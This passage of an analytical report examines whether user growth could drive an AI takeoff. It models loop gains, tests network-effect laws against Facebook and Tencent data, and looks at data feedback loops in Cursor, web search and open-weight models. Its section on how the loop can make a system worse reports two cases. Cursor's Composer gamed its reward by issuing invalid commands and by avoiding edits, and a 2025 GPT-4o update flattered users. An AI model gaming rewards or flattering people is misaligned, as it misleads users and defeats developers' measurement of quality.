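| 4 to 8 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 8 to 16 | 0.43 | 0.80 |

The loop speeds up and then slows down only because it runs out of new users. The users are as helpful as before, and the system is no harder to improve than the original equation assumed.

User growth still improves the limited version considerably, but it doesn't cause a takeoff. At time 5, when quality in the unlimited version becomes infinite, quality in the limited version is about 62. That is about four times the quality of about 16 it would have reached if the number of users had never grown.

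A larger limit would delay the slowdown. If users could grow a thousandfold, they would reach the limit after about 2.5 units of time, when quality was about 32. But only a product with fewer than eight million users has that much room to grow. AI agents might relax the limit by doing work that would otherwise need people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats gains in AI efficiency as population growth for automated researchers.

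In the same example, a 1% rise in quality raises the number of users by 2%. If those users stay, they eventually raise quality by a further 1.5%. The general formula is k = αβ/(1 − φ), which here gives 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and k passes 1 exactly when p does. Burtsev uses the same kind of ratio, dividing the strength of the feedback by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Once the number of users reaches its limit, α is effectively zero, and so is the loop gain.

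### Leaks and rising difficulty

Users can also give less back, like the lawyer who spends the time she saves on more contracts. If users always contribute half of what the model assumed, p stays the same, but the unlimited example becomes infinite at about time 6.2 instead of 5.

A leak that grows with quality has a much larger effect. If each user's average contribution falls by 37% every time quality doubles, p drops from 1.2 to exactly 1, and growth is only exponential. Such a fall is plausible because early users of a product are often enthusiasts who report faults and build tools for it, while later users may only want it to work. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for AI workers whom developers divert from improving AI to other tasks. Diverting a constant share of them only delays the explosion, but diverting a share that rises quickly enough prevents it.

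Difficulty may rise faster than a constant φ allows. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a program already running at 50% of its maximum efficiency can at most double its efficiency, regardless of earlier gains. They also describe "growth spurts", in which AI greatly improves one part of a process until the unimproved part limits the whole process. If two necessary steps take an hour each, making one of them a thousand times faster saves less than half the total time.

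In Burtsev's model, the difficulty of improving the system grows without bound as the system approaches the limit of its current technology. A loop can therefore start below the threshold, cross it, improve the system rapidly for a while, and drop below it again. A new scientific idea could raise the limit and start another period of rapid improvement. This pattern is plausible for AI, though Burtsev chose his numbers to illustrate different possibilities, not to forecast dates.

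### Loops that cross between groups

Improvements at one company can lead to improvements at another, so two companies can sustain an explosion together even if neither could alone. Suppose that each has a loop gain of 0.6, below the threshold of 1. If every improvement at one company also produces an improvement half as large at the other, one unit of improvement leads to 1.1 units across the pair, which is above the threshold.

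Burtsev proves the general version of this result and uses it to compare two imaginary research systems. In one, three closed laboratories keep most improvements to themselves, while in the other, three groups share improvements freely but put in 20% less effort and take longer to complete each loop. The open groups move from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI in 2.8 years, while the closed laboratories take 6.1 years. These figures depend on his assumptions, but they support one part of the case for IA networks. Measuring a network's loop gain requires following improvements across the whole network, since estimating each company separately could miss most of the feedback.

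### Generation time

In the equations so far, users respond immediately to better quality and developers benefit immediately from new users. In practice, each pass through the loop takes time, which Ord calls the generation time, by analogy with the average age of parents when their children are born.

Some loops in AI development, such as an AI agent rewriting its own instructions and tools, take seconds. Others, such as training a new model, take months, and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) observe in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that developers can put improved software back to work almost immediately, while better hardware usually depends on years of manufacturing and construction.

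Generation time differs from doubling time, which also depends on how much each pass achieves. A loop that doubles capability with each one-second pass has the same doubling time as a loop that quadruples it with each two-second pass. But the second loop's generation time is twice as long, which changes what can happen later.

If every pass takes at least some fixed minimum time, only a finite number of passes fit into any finite period. Each pass adds a finite amount of capability, so capability cannot become infinite in that period, however strong the loop is. Ord proves that it can become infinite in a finite period only if the passes shorten towards zero quickly enough. Passes lasting 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on would all fit into one year, but passes lasting 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on would not fit into any finite period, because their total length has no limit.

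Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a model in which AI workers improve only after a fixed delay. If we add such a delay to the unlimited example above, so that users respond to quality one unit of time late, quality at time 5 is about 120 instead of infinite. Growth is still faster than exponential, but quality remains finite at all times.

For a takeoff, the number of passes matters more than whether the equation becomes infinite. A loop with a generation time of one year would have only three or four passes in which to produce a rapid takeoff. A weaker loop may complete many more in that time if each pass is shorter. Suppose one loop has a k of 3 and takes three years per pass, while another has a k of 1.1 and takes two weeks. After three years, the slow loop has completed one pass, and its latest gain is three times its first. The fast loop has completed 78 passes, and its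 latest gain is about 1,700 times its first.

Burtsev gives a formula for this effect. When research itself is very fast, the rate at which gains amplify approaches ln(k)/T, where ln is the natural logarithm and T is the generation time. Tripling T cuts the rate to a third. Tripling k has a smaller effect if k is already large, because the logarithm rises slowly.

A loop that is too weak won't become explosive, no matter how fast it runs. If k is 0.9 and each cycle takes one day, the loop produces almost all of its benefit within a month, and the total levels off at ten times the first gain. Very short loops may also run out of improvements quickly. Ord doubts that an agent could improve itself without limit by rewriting its instructions and tools, because the underlying model would remain the same.

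He thinks generation times will probably fall for a while and then reach a minimum. Progress would begin at the speed of human research, accelerate as AI shortened the loop, continue at a high but roughly constant percentage rate, and finally level off. An explosion could be hard to manage even if growth never became infinite. If AI made research only ten times faster, people would have to deal with ten years of progress every year.

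User-driven loops seem particularly likely to have a high minimum time per pass, because people take time to adopt a better version even if developers can release it quickly. This delay limits how many passes fit into a short takeoff, unless the important contributions come from users who are already active.

### What evidence must supply

Past growth alone is not enough to tell which case applies. If β were 0.15 instead of 0.3 in the worked example, p would be 0.9 and the loop would slow down from the start. But the first doubling would take 0.72 units of time instead of 0.65, and ordinary measurement errors could hide that difference. Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an observer would have to see to tell accelerating progress from steady progress. If each improvement made the next arrive 1% faster, their formula gives about 70, even for an observer who knew the initial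 pace exactly and saw every improvement.

The exponents also depend on the scale used to measure quality. Chess ratings are logarithms of a measure of playing strength, so the same progress can look linear in ratings and exponential in strength. Ord notes that there is no agreed way to assign numbers to intelligence. Researchers who estimate p should therefore state their measure of quality and use it for every link in the loop.

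Five kinds of evidence are needed.

- **α, the response of users to quality:** how many more people use a system after it improves, when its price and advertising stay the same. The answer is likely to fall as the product runs out of potential users, so figures from its early years may be misleading.
- **β, the contribution of users to improvement:** how much faster a system improves when it has more users. Data, lent computers, payments and new subsystems may each have a different value.
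- **φ, the effect of current quality on further improvement:** whether a constant number of users can maintain the same percentage growth. Cunningham and colleagues report that the corresponding value is well below 1 in traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors.
- **The limits:** how far the number of users, their contributions and the system's quality can rise before the exponents change.
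- **The delays:** how long users take to respond, and how long developers take to turn their contributions into a better system. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

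## Users who attract more users

Step 4 of the argument is that a better system attracts more users. Many products also attract users through network effects, where each user gets more value from the product as more people use it, even if the product itself has not improved.

### Direct and indirect effects

A telephone is useless if nobody else has one, and each new subscriber gives the others one more person to call. This is a direct network effect. An indirect network effect works through a second group. When more people buy a smartphone, developers have more reason to write apps for it, and the apps attract more buyers. According to the magazine Regulation (2017), network effects are usually indirect.

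Someone who asks an AI assistant to draft a letter gets little direct benefit from its other users, unless the developer learns from how they use it, which is a separate feedback loop. Other users are more likely to help indirectly, since companies prefer to build tools for assistants that many people use.

### How value grows with size

Around 1980 Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of the Ethernet system for linking computers, was trying to persuade customers to build larger networks. In a network of n users, each can connect to n − 1 others, which makes n(n − 1) possible connections. If all the connections are equally valuable, the value of the network grows roughly with n².

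The cost grows only in proportion to the number of users, n, so above some size the network is worth more than it costs. *Metcalfe's Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networks* (Metcalfe, 2006) defines this "critical mass" as C/A users, where C is the cost of connecting one user and A is the value of one possible connection. The first Ethernet card from Metcalfe's company cost $5,000 in 1980. If a connection to one other user was worth $50 (an invented figure), the network needed 100 users to pay for itself. By 1982 the card cost $1,000, and 20 users would have been enough.

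Bob Briscoe, Andrew Odlyzko and Benjamin Tilly deny that all connections are equally valuable. Their article, quoted at length in textstream's *Metcalfe's Law is Wrong* (2006), ranks the people who write to you by how many emails they send. It values the second at half as much as the first, the third at a third as much, and so on. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1) grows roughly like the logarithm of n. Since each of the n people gets about that much value, the network is worth about n log n. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Confronting the Limits of Networks* doubts that value grows as n² for a similar reason, which is that an average American's telephone would not become much more valuable if everyone in China and India suddenly had one.

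Reed (1999), in *That Sneaky Exponential*, counted groups instead of pairs. Ten people can form 45 pairs but 1,013 groups of two or more. Each newcomer roughly doubles the number of possible groups, because every earlier group can form with or without them. If a network makes groups easy to form, for example through mailing lists or chat rooms, its value would then grow like 2^n, where n is the number of users.

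The rules disagree enormously about what happens when a network grows from 1,000 to 2,000 users.

| Rule | Total value multiplies by | Value per user multiplies by |
|---|---|---|
| n log n | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| n² | 4 | 2 |
| 2^n | about 10^301 | about 5 × 10^300 |

The last row cannot describe anything people would pay for or have time to use. Reed was measuring potential connections, and he pointed out that users' money and attention grow only in proportion to n. He also expected eBay's returns to rise rapidly with its membership, because collectors could form groups there. According to Regulation, a trade magazine described eBay as "unstoppable" in 2001, but by 2016 eBay's revenue was only about 7% of Amazon's.

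Under n log n, each further doubling of users raises the value per user by a smaller percentage. The Kurzweil Library's *Researchers* (2005) gives the example of joining two networks of 1,048,576 members each. The combined network is worth only 5% more than the two apart, whereas under n² it would be worth 100% more. Under n log n, a service that grows from one billion users to two billion becomes only about 3% more valuable to each of them.

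Metcalfe replied that his law was mostly about small networks approaching critical mass. He conceded that the value per connection might fall in a large network, since people can get too much email. He also challenged his critics to test their rule on real networks. Nobody had tested either rule that way.

### Facebook and Tencent

Metcalfe did the first test himself in 2013, using Facebook's revenue as a stand-in for its value. In *Tencent and Facebook Data Validate Metcalfe's Law* (2015), Zhang, Liu and Xu added Tencent, the Chinese company behind the messaging services QQ and WeChat. They found that n² fitted both companies' data better than the three other rules they tried.

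Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Facebook and Tencent Data Fit a Cube Law Better than Metcalfe's Law*, repeated the test with Facebook data from 2004 to 2020 and Tencent data from 2003 to 2019. They again measured value by annual revenue, and they measured size by the number of monthly users. The table gives each rule's typical error as a percentage of the gap between the company's lowest and highest revenue.

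| Rule | Facebook | Tencent |
|---|---|---|
| n | 14.84% | 16.85% |
| n log n | 14.32% | 16.43% |
| n² | 5.65% | 10.91% |
| n³ | 2.55% | 8.48% |
| n⁴ | 6.79% | 7.73% |

Revenue clearly grew faster than the number of users, but the best-fitting rule depended on when the data ended. For Facebook, it was n² (where n is the number of users) if the data ended in 2013 and n³ if they ended in any later year. The exponent in a stable law of network value should not change as more years of data are added.

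The last year of Tencent's data is even harder to explain by user numbers. Between 2018 and 2019, its users fell from 1.91 billion to 1.89 billion while its revenue rose from $45.46 billion to $54.08 billion, which helped make n⁴ the best fit. When Zhang and Xu left out revenue unrelated to the social network, such as income from financial services, n³ fitted best again.

Even a perfect fit would not show that users caused the revenue. Suppose a service doubles its users over five years while a booming economy leads advertisers to pay twice as much per user. Revenue quadruples, exactly as n² predicts, even if no user gains anything from the others. Facebook's revenue per user rose from $8.97 in 2014 to $30.70 in 2020, but its costs per user also roughly tripled, so it may have been selling a better or more elaborate service. Revenue can also increase the number of users, because it pays for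 the features and marketing that attract them.

Van Hove (2016), in *Testing Metcalfe's law*, warned that a proper test may have to account for changes in a network's quality over time. Zhang and Xu tried this, using cost per user to measure quality. All the fits improved, but some coefficients in the n, n log n and n² models were negative, which would mean that a larger or better network earned less. Size and quality probably rose too closely together to be separated using fewer than twenty annual figures.

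The kind of service matters too. *Networks, Revenues and Enterprise Value* found that n² fitted Facebook best but plain n was better for Netflix. This makes sense, because you can enjoy a film without other subscribers. An assistant that drafts letters is more like Netflix in this respect.

### Why adoption slows down

Zhang and Xu also fitted an S-shaped curve to the number of users:

n(t) = p / (1 + e^(−v(t − h)))

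Here p is the eventual peak, v sets the speed of adoption, and h is the date when the service reaches half its peak. The curve has a simple cause, which is easier to see in the equation for its slope:

dn/dt = vn(1 − n/p)

The term vn represents existing users bringing in new ones. The bracket is the fraction of potential users who have not joined yet. With Facebook's fitted v of 0.35, the number of users grows by about 31% a year when the service has a tenth of its eventual users, but by 3.5% a year when it has nine-tenths. Growth slows even if people recommend the service as warmly as before, because most of their friends already use it.

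The peak number of users is much harder to forecast than the shape of the growth curve. The 2015 study estimated that Facebook would peak at 1.45 billion users and Tencent at 2.61 billion. The later fit raised Facebook's peak to 3.03 billion and lowered Tencent's to 2.18 billion. An early forecast can be wrong by a factor of two, but in a user-driven takeoff that would mean only one extra doubling.

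### Value and capability

All these rules describe value to users or the revenue a company earns from them, but a takeoff requires growth in the ability to solve problems. A messaging service could grow from a thousand users to a billion without any change to its software. It would become indispensable because leaving it would mean losing touch with friends, customers and perhaps an employer, even though the software could do nothing new.

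The users may be able to solve more problems together because they can reach more people who know things. In that sense the service is part of an IA network that may have become more capable. The number of possible connections doesn't measure this, because n² is the same whether a billion people send each other jokes or research results.

The model of users and quality makes the difference precise. In that model, α is the response of users to quality, and β is how much more users help to improve the system. A network effect adds a response of users to other users:

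U = aQ^γ U^ν

The exponent γ (gamma) is the direct response to quality, and ν (nu), which is below 1 here, is the strength of the network effect. Solving for U gives α = γ/(1 − ν). If γ is 1, α is 1 with no network effect and 2 when ν is 0.5.

With the earlier values of β = 0.3 and φ = 0.6, the growth exponent p is 0.9 without the network effect and 1.2 with it. A network effect can therefore make a loop explosive, at least until new users run out. But α affects p only through its product with β, so if extra users don't improve the system, β is zero and p equals φ, however strongly users attract one another.

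### AI assistants in 2026

Use of AI assistants has grown very fast. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users at the start of November 2026, 200 million more than two months earlier, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). The two figures are not comparable, because someone who opens an app once a month counts as a monthly user but, in most weeks, not as a weekly one.

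Fast adoption is not evidence of a strong network effect. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* reports that Facebook took eight and a half years to reach a billion users. Facebook depended on people's friends being there, whereas the first person to use ChatGPT could already get useful answers.

The largest assistant has lost share to its rivals, whereas strong network effects should also have widened its lead. Fortune (2026) reported figures from the app-data company Apptopia showing that ChatGPT's share of app use fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2%. The research company Sensor Tower separately estimated the shares at the end of May 2026 at 46.4% for ChatGPT, 27.7% for Gemini and 10.3% for Anthropic's Claude, according to IT之家's *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026).

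Shares of website traffic are slightly different. 林 (2026), in *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半*, reported October shares of 55.7% for ChatGPT, 24.2% for Gemini and 11.5% for Claude. ChatGPT's share had recovered a little since April, while Gemini's had fallen from about 27.8% in May. Claude's share had grown fivefold in a year, from 2.3%, even though it started with far fewer users than either rival. These figures exclude mobile apps, so they miss much of Gemini's use on Android phones.

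Sensor Tower linked ChatGPT's falling share to people starting to move between assistants. The shares it reports are proportional to its estimates of monthly users, which were over 1.1 billion for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. Someone who uses two assistants therefore appears to count twice, so ChatGPT's share can fall even if nobody leaves it. Using two takes little effort, since a person can put the same question to both in separate browser tabs. A market is much more likely to settle on one product when using two takes a lot of effort or money and the products are nearly alike.

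The market is still concentrated. Sensor Tower estimates that the top three assistants accounted for 89% of the time people spent in assistant apps. But an assistant can become large without network effects. Google puts Gemini into Search, Android, Chrome and its office software, so people come across it without looking for it.

Businesses also seem willing to try models from outside the leading companies. Some American firms use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in 2025 that the company relied on Alibaba's Qwen model. A firm that runs such a model on its own machines doesn't have to pay the developer or share data with it, so the developer can gain users without getting much that helps it improve the model.

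A company can choose a model freely and still become tied to it later. Once it has built products around the model, it has to test and adjust them again before switching to another.

### What could make switching harder

An assistant that remembers a user's projects, preferences and past mistakes is harder to replace, because a new one would have to learn them from scratch. This is a switching cost, not a network effect, because one person's stored memories don't become more useful when someone else joins. Letting users export their memories would make switching much easier.

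Shared workspaces create a network effect. If fifty colleagues keep their documents, instructions and AI agents in one system, each new colleague makes it more useful to the rest, and anyone who stops using it loses access to the others' work. But the effect may not extend beyond the company. Reed described this problem in the 1990s with Lotus Notes, a program for office teams that Lotus had designed for use within large companies. That design made it hard to form groups across company boundaries, and Reed expected products without that restriction to win.

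Agents that deal with one another could have a much wider effect. If a traveller's agent could negotiate only with hotel agents on the same platform, more hotels would attract more travellers, and vice versa. Gemini can already carry out tasks across more than 40 apps on Android phones, so app makers may have a similar reason to support the most popular assistants. If agents from different companies can communicate through a common standard, the whole market shares the network effect, as with email, and no single company gains much from it.

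Strong lock-in could weaken the loop. Users who cannot easily leave will stay even if a rival improves faster, so the number of users depends less on the system's quality, and the company has less reason to spend their payments on improving it.

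## Users whose data improve the system

In a data feedback loop, people's use of a product produces data, the data improve the product, and the better product draws more use. A network effect, by contrast, can bring a product a billion users without any change to its software. How far a data feedback loop can go depends on how quickly the developer can turn data into improvements and how much each additional user's data add to what the developer already has.

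### One pass through the loop

The company behind Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, trains two of its models on customers' responses to them. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion, while Composer is an agent that carries out whole requests. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described in March 2026 how they update Composer. (RL is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some actions and penalising others.)

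1. A programmer asks Composer for a change, then keeps the result, rewrites it or complains. This response usually comes within an hour.
2. Software on the programmer's computer logs the response and sends it to the company.
3. The company collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from such exchanges and converts the responses into rewards.
4. A training program adjusts the model so that actions with high rewards become more likely.
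5. The company runs the new version on a set of test tasks, in case it has become worse at something.
6. If the results are good, the company releases the new version, and programmers start responding to it.

The whole pass takes about five hours, so Composer can improve several times a day. Most developers release a new model only every few months.

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simplified example of Tab's reward, in which Tab should show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average (0.4 × 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.25), so Tab should show it. One with a 10% chance earns −0.15 on average, so Tab should show nothing. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent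 Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of this loop, in which a suggestion counts as rejected if the programmer doesn't accept it within ten seconds.

Each pass of this kind of training needs new responses to the current version of the model, because responses to an older version don't show how people will react to what has changed. For Tab, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, or roughly 25 to 33 million in that time. With twice as many users, the company could collect the same data in half the time, but releasing the new version would take as long as before.

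The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). This was an improvement because programmers had fewer bad suggestions to ignore, but they didn't get noticeably more useful code out of Tab.

For Composer 1.5, the company compared versions by giving them to different groups of users. Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These look like total gains rather than gains per pass. If each five-hour pass brought a 2.28% gain, the gains would compound to about 26-fold in a month.

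So this loop has a very short generation time but modest gains. The passes may also get longer as the system improves, whereas explosive growth in a finite time would require them to keep getting shorter. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks and return to the user only every few hours or less often. The feedback will then be more informative, because the user judges finished work, but it will arrive more slowly.

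Most of Composer's ability came from an open-source model rather than from user data. According to Sequoia Capital, its developers started with that model and then specialised it around the way people use Cursor.

### Why more data help less and less

A language model's loss is roughly how badly it predicts text. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) note in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that loss falls as a power law in the size of the dataset. Suppose a system's error is proportional to n^(−0.1), where n is the amount of data. Ten times as much data then cuts the error by about 21%, since 10^(−0.1) ≈ 0.79, and the next tenfold increase cuts the remaining error by another 21%. Halving the error takes 2^10 = 1,024 times as much data, so a service that grew from a million users to a billion would only about halve its error.

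If quality is one divided by error, 1% more data raises quality by 0.1%. Suppose a 1% rise in quality attracts α% more users, and each supplies the same amount of data. The loop gain k is then 0.1α. With the α of 2 from the worked example, k is 0.2, the same as for Yudkowsky's compiler. For k to reach the threshold of 1, a 1% rise in quality would have to attract 10% more users.

The weak point of this calculation is that it measures quality by loss. Kolt and colleagues stress that loss is a poor guide to what a model can do, since particular abilities are hard to predict and can seem to appear suddenly. A small fall in loss might come with a large gain in some useful skill, which would raise k for a while.

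The economists Maryam Farboodi and Laura Veldkamp built a model of economic growth in which firms get data as a by-product of doing business and use it to make better forecasts, such as which goods customers will want. A firm with little data may see increasing returns at first, because better forecasts bring in more business, which produces more data. But data can at best make forecasts perfect, and a perfect forecast has finite value, so better forecasts alone cannot sustain growth forever. Data might sustain growth if it also helped people invent things, but that is a different process from using clicks and ratings to tune an existing product.

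### Learning across users and learning about one user

An AI assistant may learn from thousands of corrections that people dislike long answers to simple questions, and the developer can then shorten those answers for everyone. It may also learn that one user likes her meeting notes in Spanish, which is useful only to her.

The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright distinguish across-user learning, where what a firm learns from some customers improves the product for others, from within-user learning, where what it learns from a customer improves the product for that same customer. They explain in Oxera's *Data-enabled learning* (2021) that only across-user learning creates a data network effect. Within-user learning, such as an assistant's memory of a customer's projects, can give existing customers a reason to stay, but it adds nothing to β in the model of users and quality.

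*Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) includes both kinds of learning in a model of competing firms. A firm's advantage depends on the shape of its learning curve and how much data it has already accumulated, among other things. In a business article quoted in Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge—and When It Can’t*, Hagiu and Wright call it "usually wrong" to think, as many executives do, that customer data will start a cycle that eventually pushes their competitors aside.

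The two kinds of learning can reinforce each other. Schäfer and Sapi (2023) studied search data from Yahoo in *Complementarities in learning from data* and found that the search engine learned faster from its users as a group when it had more data on each of them. For instance, if people who search for "jaguar" click on different results, it helps to know which of them usually read about cars. A service with loyal users may therefore learn more than one with the same number of users who come and go.

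### Evidence from web search

For decades, search engines have used people's clicks to improve their results. Each click is weak evidence that one result is better than the others, and the engine can use it to rank the results for the next person who types the same words.

*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with Cliqz, a small German search engine. In April 2020 Cliqz produced results for 5,000 search queries using twelve different amounts of its data, from 0.1% to 100%, without changing its algorithm. Two research assistants and several hundred online workers then rated the results for 493 of the queries on a seven-point scale. They also rated results from Google and Bing, without knowing which engine had produced each result.

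For popular queries, Cliqz's results were about as good as Google's and stopped improving once it used about 20% of its data. For rare queries, its results were much worse than Google's and were still improving when it used all its data. People typed a typical rare query only about once a week, but such queries made up 74% of the traffic.

A data loop can remain useful after the system has enough data on common cases, because some new users ask new things as well as repeating what others have asked. The same is probably true of AI assistants. A developer with millions of requests for cover letters may have very few about maintaining a particular model of crane.

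Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, measured both halves of the loop. To find out how data improve quality, they followed 43,991 queries that were new to Bing for a year. They measured quality by how often people clicked on the top result, and counted only changes that came from Bing reordering its results. The click rate rose with the logarithm of the number of searches, so each doubling of the data added about the same number of percentage points. They estimate that Bing's click rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8% if it had Google's data as well as its own. Google has about eight times as many users as Bing on American desktop computers.

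Researchers ran a field experiment with 2,354 people to find out how users respond to search quality. They paid some Google users to switch to Bing for two weeks and, for a random subset of them, secretly reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results. The reversal made people rate Bing lower but reduced its market share by only 3.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.9, so the true effect could be zero or as much as about 9 points.

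Allcott and colleagues then combine the two halves. If Google had to share its click data with Bing, Google's market share would stay at 88.9%. When something else changed the market shares, the data loop made the change only about 1% larger, which is a loop gain of roughly 0.01 in this report's terms. Assuming the largest response to quality that their data allow makes the effect larger but still minor.

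Trying Bing had a much larger effect than improving it. Of the Google users who accepted $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 33% chose to keep it afterwards. Many people had underestimated it.

The two studies may seem to disagree about the value of data because Cliqz was tiny and Bing is large. With diminishing returns, extra data can help a newcomer a great deal and a large service very little. A takeoff needs the loop to stay strong when the system is already large, so the Bing estimate is more relevant.

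However, this estimate may not apply to AI. Allcott and colleagues call their analysis of data speculative, because it covers only new queries and rests on strong assumptions. They found that 34% of people never pay enough attention to change their search engine. Users of AI assistants seem more willing to switch, and the assistants have more room to improve. But even if both links were five times as strong, k would be only about 0.25.

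### How the loop can make a system worse

Training on user responses improves whatever the reward measures, which may differ from what the developer wants. At first, Cursor's company left out of the training data any exchange in which Composer gave an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to give invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. The company fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not lose points for code it had not written. The share of replies containing an edit fell sharply until the company changed the reward.

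Measures that sound sensible can have the same problem. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the makers of the coding assistant Copilot originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate. They realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, and began to count how much of the accepted code programmers kept.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool with such tricks than automatic tests are, because users are trying to get something done and will notice if they don't. This is plausible for code, where failures are often visible, but less so for advice, where users may like an answer because it is wrong.

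In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter people, endorse poor ideas and encourage impulsive decisions. The company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI later explained that a new reward drawing on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update had done well on the usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

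More users would not have prevented this. More ratings reduce random error, but if people tend to prefer praise, a billion ratings only measure that preference more precisely. The episode also casts doubt on the link between quality and growth, because a flattering assistant could attract more users and collect more ratings while its advice got worse. The loop would then produce growth without the improvement in quality that matters for a takeoff.

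Data can also deteriorate without anyone rating anything. People publish text that AI systems wrote, and developers collect it from the internet to train later models. Kolt and colleagues warn that errors and biases could compound from one generation of models to the next. People paid to label data sometimes have an AI model do the work, so data that appear to come from humans may come from a model.

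Knowledge can disappear when a model trains only on another model's output. Suppose a fact appears in one in every thousand texts a model writes, and the next model learns only from a thousand of those texts. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37). If none does, the next model cannot learn it, and neither can any later model that trains only on its predecessor's output.

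Training on model output is not always harmful. Kolt and colleagues note that it was central to reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1. It works best where developers can check the output before using it, for example by running generated code or comparing a mathematics answer with the known solution. This helps AI progress in general but weakens the user-driven loop, because a developer who can generate and check examples automatically needs less data from users.

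### Why open-weight models stay close

If data from users were decisive, the developers of the most popular assistants should be increasing their lead over everyone else. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the best open-weight models with the best closed models, which companies offer only as a service. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind.

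The gap shows no clear tendency to grow. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024. DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro followed, in order, and were 130, 95 and 64 days behind at release. Amazon's Ergo, released after them on 1 December 2026, was 175 days behind. Over the same period, the largest assistants gained hundreds of millions of users.

Three months is probably an underestimate, because companies may reach a given score with private models before they release anything. Other comparisons also find larger gaps. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, which developers cannot easily prepare for. Barry finds a gap of six to seven months for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. But even ten months is a short time to catch up with a company that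 has a billion users, if its models are good because of those users' data.

One explanation is that other things matter more than user data. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* attributes the success of that earlier Moonshot model to good work in known areas such as data, algorithms and training environments, with "far, far fewer resources" than Anthropic or OpenAI had. A developer can buy or generate much of the data it needs, and the first few million examples from users may provide most of the benefit of data from a billion users.

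The other explanation is distillation, in which a developer asks a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had done this. If user data improved the stronger model, some of that improvement passes to the new model, even though its developer never had those users.

Klein and colleagues describe an experiment at a smaller Chinese search engine that used the market leader's suggestions to help produce its own. When the researchers cut off the engine's access to those suggestions for some users, clicks on its own suggestions fell by 4.6%. The smaller engine had been benefiting from the leader's data without obtaining the data directly.

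A small gap could therefore mean that user data add little, or that they add a lot but the gains leak to competitors within months. In the second case, the data loop would be weak for any single company but stronger for the industry as a whole, because one company's users would be improving everybody's models. Comparing companies cannot show which explanation is right, but an experiment like the one at Cliqz could. A developer would train copies of the same model on different amounts of user data, then compare them on difficult tasks that did not come from users.

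## Users who lend their own computers

New users can strengthen a system most directly by lending it their computers. Yudkowsky once planned to run his seed AI on computers lent this way, but he soon dropped the idea. How much the extra computing power helps depends on whether developers can divide the work among distant computers.

### Independent pieces of work

In volunteer computing, a server splits a large problem into pieces and sends one to each volunteer's computer. The computer works on its piece and returns the result. The server checks the result, for example by giving the same piece to a second computer, and combines it with the others.

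Factoring, or finding the primes that multiply to make a number, was one of the first problems that people shared out over the internet. In 1993 and 1994, about 600 volunteers with some 1,600 machines factored a 129-digit number called RSA-129. Each machine searched for numbers with a particular property and emailed them to the organisers. The organisers didn't need to trust the volunteers, because checking these numbers was much faster than finding them. But the last step had to process all the results together, and it ran on a single supercomputer.

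SETI@home, which searched radio-telescope recordings for signals from other civilisations, divided its work similarly. Volunteers' computers searched the recordings, and a research institute's cluster in Germany did the later processing, according to *SETI@home: Data Analysis and Findings* (2025). The project started in May 1999 and peaked at about a million active participants. Korpela and colleagues (2025), in *SETI@home: Data Acquisition and Front-End Processing*, attribute this growth to a year of worldwide media coverage, after which the number of volunteers gradually declined.

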